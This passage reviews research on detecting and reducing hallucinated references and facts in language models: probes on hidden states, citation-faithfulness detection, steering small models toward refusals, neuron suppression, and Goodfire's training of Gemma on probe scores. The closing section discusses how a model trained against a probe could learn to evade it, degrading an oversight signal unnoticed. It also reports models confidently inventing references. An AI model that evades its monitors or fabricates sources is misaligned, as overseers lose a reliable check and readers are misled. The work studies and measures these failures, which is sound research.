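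A better question to ask the model about a reference is who wrote the title it has just given. Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) tried this in *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, an early attempt to catch fabricated references without looking them up. They asked each of six models for five titles on each of 200 computer science topics. They counted a title as fabricated if a Bing search for the exact words found nothing, a rule that matched the judgement of four experts on at least 99 of 100 titles. By that measure, GPT-4 fabricated 46.8% of its titles and the original ChatGPT 59.6%.

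The researchers then asked the same model who wrote each paper, three times in separate conversations, and had it estimate how much the lists of names overlapped. For the invented "Communication Complexity and Applications: A Survey", the model gave three lists with no name in common. They also asked it directly, ten times, whether each paper existed. In GPT-4 the two methods worked about equally well, with AUCs of 0.878 for the question about authors and 0.887 for the best direct question. The question about authors did better in ChatGPT and the largest Llama 2 model, and combining the two kinds of question gave the best results. Neither worked well in the smallest models.

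The check fails when a fabricated title resembles a famous one. GPT-4 invented "Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making" and, all three times, credited it to Hillier and Lieberman, who wrote the real *Introduction to Operations Research*. The check can also fail on real papers whose authors the model can't recall. That may still be common, since Topaz and colleagues found that models from 2025 and 2026 often invent coauthors for real papers. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with this check on current models. In long answers, asking a model whether its own sentence contains an error did much worse than the probes, with AUCs of 0.58 to 0.68 in the Llama 3 models.

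### Errors built on strong associations

The Hillier and Lieberman case illustrates a wider objection to detecting errors from internal signals. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (first titled "Large Language Models Do NOT Really Know What They Don't Know") argues that hidden states reflect whether a model is recalling something rather than whether its answer is true. A model may use the strong association between Barack Obama's name and Chicago to answer correctly that he taught law there, or wrongly that he was born there, and its internal processing will look much the same in both cases.

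To test this, Cheang, Chan and colleagues had Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B complete 12,293 facts from Wikidata. They then blocked attention from the end of the prompt to the subject's name and measured how much the model's probabilities changed. They called a wrong answer associated if it depended on the name more than the average right answer did, and unassociated otherwise. The table shows AUCs for how well four signals separated each kind of error from right answers.

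| Signal | Llama, associated | Llama, unassociated | Mistral, associated | Mistral, unassociated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe at the end of the subject's name | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Probe on attention to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Probe at the last token of the prompt | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |

The study's design partly explains this result. The team identified associated errors by how much they depended on attention to the name, so a probe on attention was bound to do poorly on them. But the probes on the hidden states also did poorly, even though the team did not use those states to sort the errors.

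A detector can score well overall and still be poor at catching associated errors, because these were only 16% of Llama's mistakes. A detector with an AUC of 0.69 on associated errors and 0.93 on the rest would have an overall AUC of 0.89, about what Obeso and colleagues report for long answers. They don't report results for associated errors separately, so their detector could have the same weakness. The share of associated errors rose to about 29% for the most popular subjects. It may be even higher among fabricated references, since the names in the fabricated references that get published tend to belong to prolific authors.

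Some evidence points the other way. Semantic entropy separated right from wrong trivia answers in Llama 3.3 70B with an AUC of 0.81, while the linear probe reached 0.95 on the same questions. The probe therefore probably catches some errors that the model repeats consistently, which semantic entropy can't detect because it measures disagreement between answers. The probes also worked on mathematics problems, where there is no name to recognise. An AUC of 0.69 is weak but better than guessing, and it comes from a small model and one-line prompts. Nobody has tested whether associated errors are easier to detect in a 70-billion-parameter model or in a long answer with more context.

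A broader test supports the objection. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) tested 14 detection and prevention methods on two models, counting only confident wrong answers as hallucinations. The methods mostly detected expressed uncertainty, giving higher scores to replies such as "I don't know" than to confident errors. Fabricated references are almost always confident errors, since they have the same format as real ones and seldom come with any sign of doubt.

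### Artificial errors and natural ones

Some of the optimism about probes came from experiments on errors that researchers had supplied. *Do LLMs Know about Hallucination?* (2024), for example, gives a model the same question with a correct answer and with a hallucinated one, and finds that the change in its hidden states contains a lot of information about which answer is true. In an influential 2023 experiment, Azaria and Mitchell trained a probe on true sentences and on false ones made by swapping in a random value, such as "Hydrogen has an atomic number of 34", which few models would write unprompted.

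Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025) repeated that experiment in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* and got nearly the same results. For Llama 2 7B, the probe was right about 83% of the time at its best layer. Accuracy fell to 74% when they replaced the random values with ones that were plausible according to the model. It fell to 59% on sentences the model had written in answer to trivia questions, compared with about 50% for guessing.

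The 59% in this last result comes from probes trained on the model's own answers, so it shows that these errors were hard to detect even with suitable training. It doesn't show, as is sometimes claimed, that training on artificial errors fails to prepare a probe for natural ones. The choice of questions also made the errors harder to detect, because Servedio and colleagues kept only questions that the model got right in about half of ten attempts. The trivia test for the token-by-token detector kept only questions its model always got right or always got wrong. This difference and the newer, larger model probably explain a good part of the gap between near-chance accuracy in one study and an AUC of 0.95 in the other.

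*Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* (2023) tests transfer more directly, on tasks where the answer has to agree with a text in the prompt. On one dataset, probes trained and tested on natural errors had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.75. In the two conditions that mixed natural and artificial errors, F1 was 0.66 and 0.17. On another dataset the drop was smaller, from 0.94 to 0.83 and 0.90. The paper finds no strong evidence that detecting artificial errors carries over to other kinds. A likely cause, according to *Mycelium* (2026), a review of hallucination benchmarks, is that artificial errors reflect the procedure that made them, so a probe can learn to spot the procedure.

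Training on artificial errors can transfer to genuine ones, though. *HalluPeer* (2026) covers false statements in peer reviews. Its detector, a language model trained to classify text using only artificial errors, caught all 20 genuine errors that people had found in 1,161 real reviews. But its false-alarm rate was 22.1%, which would mean roughly 250 false alarms alongside those 20 errors.

Looking references up avoids much of this problem, because a paper that doesn't exist is missing from the databases however it was invented. In *Source or It Didn't Happen*, Li, Lin and Ma (2026) built a checker that searches scholarly databases and the web, then compares each reference's fields with the records it finds. It was right on 97.1% of 2,450 artificial references and caught 97.1% of 957 fabricated ones from real conference submissions. The second set contained no genuine references, so it can't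 be used to measure false alarms. Other lookup tools are less reliable. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* found that garbled references, incomplete records and gaps in the databases caused problems for five of them. Even so, no detector based on internal signals has come close to 97% recall on long answers without many false alarms.

### Citing the wrong document

Many systems now search first and give the model a numbered set of documents, so that it only has to write a marker such as "Source: 1" after each claim. The documents all exist, but the model can still cite one that doesn't support the claim. In *FACTUM*, Dassen, Kotula and colleagues (2026) try to detect this error from the model's hidden states at the digit in the marker. In their main example, a model correctly gives a dose of 100 mg but cites a document that states 10 mg. A detector of invented entities would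 miss this error because the dose is correct and the document exists.

The paper makes a similar point by tricking the reader. Its introduction cites Shakespeare's sonnets in support of a claim about citations and trust, and its ending reveals that the citation was deliberately false. A database search would not have caught this, because the sonnets exist.

The method calculates four scores. Two concern attention: how closely the state at the digit resembles the document text the model attends to, and how much attention goes to the very first token of the prompt, which seems to help models combine information from long texts. The other two use *a* and *f*, the vectors that attention and the feed-forward part add to the hidden state at each layer:

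force = ‖*f*‖

alignment = (*a* · *f*) / (‖*a*‖ × ‖*f*‖)

Force is the length of the feed-forward vector, which the team treats as a measure of how strongly the model draws on its parametric memory. Alignment is the cosine between the two vectors, so it is high when both parts move the hidden state in the same direction.

They tested this on reports that two small Llama models wrote from up to 15 documents each. A larger Llama model judged whether each cited document supported the claim, and its judgments matched those of human assessors fairly well. The best classifier had an AUC of 0.737 for the 8-billion-parameter model, compared with 0.670 for perplexity alone. It caught 69% of the wrong citations, but only 33% of the citations it flagged were wrong. Random flagging would have given 19%, since 107 of the 572 citations were wrong.

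Dassen and colleagues found that the feed-forward contribution was stronger when the citation was correct. Earlier work on systems of this kind had instead treated heavy use of parametric memory as a warning sign, because the model might not be using its documents. Dassen and colleagues suggest that the model's memory confirms what is in the document. The correlation could also arise because models cite more accurately on familiar subjects.

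Their account of alignment is less convincing. In the 3-billion-parameter model, correct citations had higher alignment. In the larger model, their alignment was higher or lower depending on the classifier, because each classifier had its own selection of features. The team interprets this as a change of strategy as models grow, but with only two models and about 100 wrong citations from each, the difference could easily be an effect of the feature selection.

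## Whether small models can be made to decline instead of invent

A detector can warn that a reference may be fabricated, but it would be better if the model declined to write it. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Vladimir Kazei examined what separates refusals from inventions in three small chat models: Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. The test consisted of 784 short factual questions about science, history, culture and cinema. None were about references, but many were about similar facts, such as who directed a film.

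### Obscure facts from before the cutoff

Models often decline questions about events after their training cutoff, the date when their training text ends. If a test contains only easy questions about the past and hard ones about recent events, a probe can predict errors from the year in the question. Kazei therefore added 153 obscure facts from before the cutoff, which were probably in the training text but which the models were likely to get wrong. Qwen's results were:

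| Questions | Correct | Wrong | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known facts, before the cutoff | 89 | 54 | 0 |
| Obscure facts, before the cutoff | 51 | 102 | 0 |
| Facts from after the cutoff | 95 | 246 | 147 |

Qwen never declined a question about the earlier period, although it got 156 of those 296 questions wrong. For example, it named Jean-Pierre Jeunet as the director of *Three Colors: Blue*, a film by Krzysztof Kieślowski. Its refusals nearly always began with a phrase like "As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023", so a recent date, rather than a missing fact, seems to trigger them. A request for a little-known paper from 1995 would contain no recent date.

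The labels are imperfect. Qwen graded its own answers, although a version of Gemini with web search gave the same label to 87% of them. An automated audit of 400 of the recent questions flagged 22 as having a wrong reference answer or a false premise, and 43 as ambiguous.

### What the question alone gives away

Kazei trained linear probes on the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. To find out how much the hidden state added, he also trained four classifiers without access to it. One used the words of the question, and another used simple properties such as its length and any year it mentioned. The third added the subject area, and the fourth also added the question's category (well-known, obscure or recent). The measure of interest is

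gain = accuracy of the best probe − accuracy of the best classifier without hidden states

The table gives the results for Qwen.

| Prediction | Always guessing the commoner outcome | Best classifier without hidden states | Best probe | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will the answer be correct? (all questions) | 70.0% | 80.0% | 82.4% | +2.4 |
| Will the answer be correct? (before the cutoff) | 52.7% | 81.8% | 84.8% | +3.0 |
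| Will the answer be correct? (obscure facts) | 66.7% | 83.0% | 80.5% | −2.5 |
| Refusal or wrong answer? | 73.2% | 82.0% | 89.4% | +7.4 |

On questions from before the cutoff, the probe did 32 points better than always guessing the more common outcome, but a classifier that never saw Qwen's hidden states did nearly as well. The 32-point gain is therefore not strong evidence that the hidden states reflect what the model knows. The three gains for correctness are all small enough to be chance. The probe also had a slight advantage, because its score is the best from 29 layers, while the score it was compared with is the best from only four classifiers.

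The gain for refusals is more reliable, at about four times the typical variation between test rounds. It is also less surprising, because the model computes its first word from the final hidden state, and Qwen's refusals nearly all start with the same word.

In the other models, the gain in refusals was 16.3 points for Gemma and 2.2 for Llama, though Llama's gain could be chance. Llama gained much more in correctness than Qwen on two existing sets of questions, PopQA (24.9 points against 4.4) and TriviaQA (21.3 against 9.6). Model size doesn't explain the difference, since a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters gained only 5.8 points on PopQA. Refusals explain little of it, because Llama still gained 20.8 and 17.7 points when Kazei left refusals out.

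Llama's probe also worked on sets of questions it was not trained on, where it kept 81% of its lead over always guessing the more common outcome. On new sets, the probes for Qwen and Gemma did worse on average than that guess. This is evidence of a general correctness signal in Llama, but part of the signal may be familiarity. Hidden states can encode which names are famous, which a classifier can't learn from the words of a few hundred questions.

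Kazei's preferred explanation is a difference in training. Meta's developers looked for questions that Llama 3 answered confidently but wrongly and trained it to refuse them, and the published reports on Qwen3 and Gemma describe nothing similar. This would also explain why Llama declined 62.9% of the PopQA questions and Qwen only 1.7%. The explanation is plausible but untested, and the models differ in many other ways.

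Small models can therefore learn to decline often, but they may also decline questions they could have answered. Llama declined 475 of the 488 questions about events after the cutoff and answered only one correctly, while Qwen answered 95 correctly. The difference could instead be because Llama's training text ends earlier.

### Pushing Qwen towards a refusal

Kazei then tried to turn inventions into refusals by steering Qwen once, at the last token of the prompt. He took one direction from the probe that separates refusals from wrong answers, and another from a sparse autoencoder feature whose direction promotes words such as "As". He found a third by using an optimiser to search for the direction that made a refusal's opening words most likely.

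The three directions are 50 to 81 degrees apart, yet each made Qwen begin nearly all its answers like refusals. The table shows results for the probe's direction on 30 questions Qwen had answered wrongly and 30 it had answered correctly. The strength of the push is relative to the length of the hidden state.

| Push | Wrong answers that now open like a refusal | Wrong answers that become refusals | Correct answers that stay correct |
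|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 0% | 100% |
| 0.3 | 50% | 13% | 87% |
| 0.9 | 97% | 30% | 57% |
| 1.8 | 100% | 30% | 53% |

Most of the new openings led to another invented answer. When asked who directed *Emilia Pérez*, a Jacques Audiard film, Qwen originally answered "Luis Llosa". After the push, it began with "As of 2024" and then named Miguel Ángel Martínez. Pushing along the other two directions also turned at most 30% of the wrong answers into refusals.

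Kazei also got refusals without changing the hidden state, by setting only the first word of the answer. Starting with "As" turned 37% of the wrong answers into refusals, and starting with "No" turned 27%. With only 30 questions, these figures are indistinguishable from the 30% for steering. Steering therefore seems to work by changing the first word, after which Qwen continues as it would after any such opening. Steering with random vectors of the same length had a much weaker effect.

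Kazei describes correct answers as largely resisting the push, which seems generous. At a strength of 0.9, 43% of them were lost, and most of those became wrong answers instead of refusals. Suppose these rates held for all 784 questions. Before the push, Qwen gave 235 correct answers and 402 wrong ones, so 63% of its answers were wrong. Afterwards it would give fewer answers, but between 64% and 72% of them would be wrong. (The range allows for the few wrong answers that steering made correct.)

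Pushing in the opposite direction turned most refusals into inventions. At a strength of 1.2, Qwen gave wrong answers to 77% of the questions it had declined, while 93% of its correct answers stayed correct. So Qwen had not been declining questions it could otherwise answer correctly, at least among these questions about recent events.

In Gemma, a push of similar strength turned 40% of wrong answers into refusals, compared with at most 20% for random vectors. A push about six times as long as the hidden state raised the share to 87%, but Kazei did not test its effect on correct answers. Llama gave too few wrong answers to recent questions for a useful test.

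### No feature for invention

The sparse autoencoder for Qwen has 32,768 features. One of them was active on every refusal, but Kazei found no similar feature for inventions. The features most associated with wrong answers responded to the topic or phrasing of the question. The evidence is limited because the autoencoder belongs to the base version of Qwen and captured only about half of the variation in the chat version's hidden states.

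Kazei concludes that Qwen invents an answer when it tries to respond as usual but lacks the necessary fact. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, an invention can start when a familiar name wrongly switches off the default refusal, whereas in Qwen the refusal never starts. Kazei groups Llama with Claude because Llama refuses so often. Frequent refusals are weaker evidence than a traced circuit, since a model could also refuse often because many things trigger a refusal.

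### Switching off neurons linked to errors

Several other teams have tried to reduce errors using internal signals. The table compares their results with the push at a strength of 0.9.

| Study | Method | Effect on inventions | Effect on correct answers | References tested? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kazei | Push towards refusal, Qwen3-1.7B | 30% became refusals | 43% lost | No |
| Gao and colleagues | Neurons suppressed, six models | Not measured on ordinary questions | No figure | No |
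| Cavus and colleagues | Neurons switched off, Gemma 3 4B | Not separated from refusals | Accuracy fell from 49.6% to 47.2% | No |
| Vankadaru and colleagues | Steering, four models on medical questions | No reliable change | No reliable change | No |
| *Features as Rewards* | Training on probe scores, Gemma 3 12B | 58% fewer with probes running, 10% fewer without | Claims per answer fell from 63.6 to 59.1 with probes running | Yes, in a quarter of the test prompts |

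Gao and colleagues call the neurons they found H-Neurons. They asked six models each trivia question ten times and, for every model, compared 1,000 questions it always got right with 1,000 it always got wrong. Classifiers that used only the H-Neurons correctly labelled 70% to 84% of new trivia answers, compared with 56% to 68% for classifiers that used the same number of random neurons. On questions about things that don't exist, such as a made-up medicine, the H-Neuron classifiers' accuracy ranged from 97% for Llama 3.3 70B to 43% for Llama 3.1 8B, which is worse than guessing.

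Gao and colleagues changed the activity of these neurons and measured what they call over-compliance, which covers accepting a false premise, following misleading text in the prompt, giving up a correct answer when challenged, or obeying a harmful request. They did not count errors on ordinary questions. Compliance generally rose as the neurons became more active, with an average slope of about 3 in the smaller models and 2.4 in the larger ones. If these slopes are in percentage points for each multiple of normal activity, switching the neurons off would lower compliance by only 2 or 3 points.

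The false-premise test is the most relevant to invented references, because a request for a nonexistent paper has a false premise. Doing better on the misleading-text test could cause new errors, because a model that cites from search results should follow the documents in its prompt and might become less willing to do so. Gao and colleagues themselves regard simple suppression as insufficient.

Cavus and colleagues did count correct answers, and switching off nine such neurons in Gemma 3 4B made it less accurate. They take the drop as confirmation that the neurons influence behaviour, but a user would want accuracy to rise. Switching off random neurons in the same layers also lowered accuracy, to 48.2%. They graded refusals as incorrect, so replacing an invented answer with a refusal would not have raised accuracy. In the experiment on Qwen2.5-32B's references, switching off the selected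 neurons likewise produced no gain distinguishable from chance.

### Errors that are easier to read than to correct

Vankadaru and colleagues tested detection and correction together, using four models and four sets of medical questions. Their probes predicted wrong answers with AUCs of 0.77 to 0.86. However, each score combines all four sets, and error rates ranged from 2% to 75% across models and sets. A probe could therefore score well just by detecting which set a question came from.

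The published counts show how much this could matter. The third column below gives the AUC of a hypothetical detector that scores each question only by the error rate of the set it comes from.

| Model | Probe, all four sets | Question set alone | Probe, within one set of exam questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioMistral 7B | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Meditron 7B | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| PMC-LLaMA 7B | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.59 |
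| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.79 |

For Meditron and PMC-LLaMA, knowing which set a question came from would be enough to get nearly the whole score, and their probes did only slightly better than guessing on the exam questions. Kazei's control showed the same problem in Qwen. The general-purpose Llama model is a better example of errors that a probe can detect, since its probe still worked well within a single set.

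The team then tried to correct the answers by steering, either by changing the neurons that contributed most or by moving the hidden state along one of two directions associated with errors. None of the 16 combinations of model and question set showed a significant benefit over the controls. Stronger steering didn't help. Some of these tests had fewer than 50 wrong answers, so they could have missed a moderate effect, but the larger ones showed no benefit either.

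### Why suppression cannot supply the missing reference

A single direction can trigger a refusal because a refusal can use the same few words whatever the question. But a correct reference needs a specific title and authors. A fixed vector added to every request can't contain a different title for each, so it can only help the model use information it has already stored.

Kazei tested this by pushing Qwen along the direction that best separated correct from wrong answers. The strongest push corrected 17% of the wrong answers, but pushing in the opposite direction had the same effect. Most of the changes came from the same five questions out of 30. Where the answer changed, Qwen had already been close to giving the right one, so almost any disturbance could produce it.

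Suppressing a title has a similar limit, because the model can write another title instead of declining. Suppose that for two unfamiliar authors, three possible first words of a title have probabilities of 39%, 32% and 29%. If we block the first, softmax raises the other two to about 52% and 48%, and the model writes one of those. If none of the three begins the title of a real paper by these authors, the reference is still fabricated.

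Suppression could help when the model has stored the right title but gives a different one, as in Claude 3.5 Haiku's answer about Karpathy. Otherwise the model has to decline or search.

*Features as Rewards* suggests how much harder it is for a small model to correct a claim than to retract it. Researchers at Goodfire, a company that studies how AI models work internally, took 1.14 million claims that a web search had failed to support. They told Gemma 3 12B that each claim had been flagged and asked it to keep, correct or retract the claim. Gemma tried to correct 47.7% of them, but only 14.7% of the corrections the researchers graded fixed the error without adding a new one. It retracted only 12.8% of the claims, but 69.4% of the graded retractions withdrew the right detail.

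### Using a probe's score as a reward

The Goodfire team then used reinforcement learning to train Gemma to handle its errors better. In this method, a model tries several responses, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Gemma first writes a long answer, and probes flag claims that are probably invented. Gemma then writes several possible corrections or retractions of each flagged claim. A copy of Gemma that doesn't get this training reads them, and other probes estimate from the copy's hidden states whether each one resolves the error.

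The reward combines this estimate with checks that the text is readable and specific. Good retractions are easier to write than good corrections, so the researchers capped the reward for retracting and aimed for 60 corrections to every 40 retractions. Scoring the first 300 steps with the probes cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 for having Gemini check the facts by web search.

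Invented claims fell by 58%, but most of this reduction depends on probes that keep running after training. The trained model alone accounts for 10 percentage points. Another 35 come from Gemma writing the rest of its answer more carefully after corrections and retractions are inserted into it. The remaining 13 come from the claims that are corrected or retracted. The original Gemma, without this training, invented about 31% fewer claims when it had the same monitoring and inserted its own corrections.

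The probes flagged 56% of the invented claims that remained in the trained model's answers. When alerted to these, Gemma corrected 22%, retracted 36% and handled 42% badly. Overall, it corrected about 12% of the remaining invented claims and retracted about 20%.

The loss of correct information is harder to determine. About 15% of the flags marked claims that were not invented, and Gemma could wrongly retract some of these. The number of claims in an answer did not change with training alone and fell by 7% with inserted corrections, but this count includes both true and false claims. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 69.2% to 67.2%, while scores on nine other tests stayed within about a point.

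This experiment is the only one in the comparison to include references. Requests for citations made up 250 of the 999 test prompts, and the 58% also covers biographies and medical and legal questions. In one example, Gemma cites a 1995 paper by "andro Bartolini" on the discovery of a planet, then states that no astronomer of that name published such a paper and credits the discovery to Michel Mayor and Didier Queloz. Gemma had the correct names available because the discovery is famous. For an obscure paper, it would be more realistic to expect a retraction without a correction.

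Gemini both labelled the data for training the probes and judged the final answers, which weakens the evaluation. If Gemini mistakes certain real papers for invented ones, training could teach Gemma to retract its references to them, and the evaluation would count this as an improvement.

### Learning to evade the probe

A model could raise its score from the probe by inventing less or by changing its hidden states so that the probe no longer detects its inventions, and training would reward either. The forum post *goodfire and training on interpretability* warns that optimising against any method for reading a model eventually degrades that method. Developers would then lose a way of detecting errors and might not notice, because the probe's scores would have improved.

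Goodfire's main safeguard is to make the reward depend on the hidden states of an untrained copy of the model. The model in training can't raise the reward by altering its own hidden states, so to cheat it would have to find wording that misleads the copy. In The Cognitive Revolution's interview *Don't Fight Backprop*, Dan Balsam and Tom McGrath of Goodfire hope that learning not to invent is easier than learning to evade. They also acknowledge that such methods are immature and probably shouldn't be used on the most advanced models yet.

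The results so far modestly support this. Gemini, which did not supply the reward during training, also found fewer inventions. The probes that supplied the reward chose good corrections equally well using the trained model's hidden states or the copy's, though the team checked this in only one run. Goodfire emphasises in its summary of *Features as Rewards* that the probes still work as monitors. For the probes that flag inventions, this is weaker evidence than it sounds, because their scores were never part of the reward, so training put little pressure on the model to evade them.

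In the student project *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) trained the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B on arithmetic puzzles. A linear probe identified correct solutions almost perfectly, but performance collapsed when they added the probe's score to the reward. This shows that an accurate detector can make a bad reward, even on a task where software can check every answer. It doesn't prove that the model learned to evade the probe, since a new reward can disrupt training in other ways.

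The two experiments differ in model, task and reward, so they don't show whether the untrained copy explains their different results. Goodfire trained for only 360 steps and accepts that evasion could appear with more. A longer run on references could test this by comparing the probes' scores with a database search at regular intervals. If the scores kept improving while the share of real papers did not, the model would be learning to evade the probes instead of citing real work.
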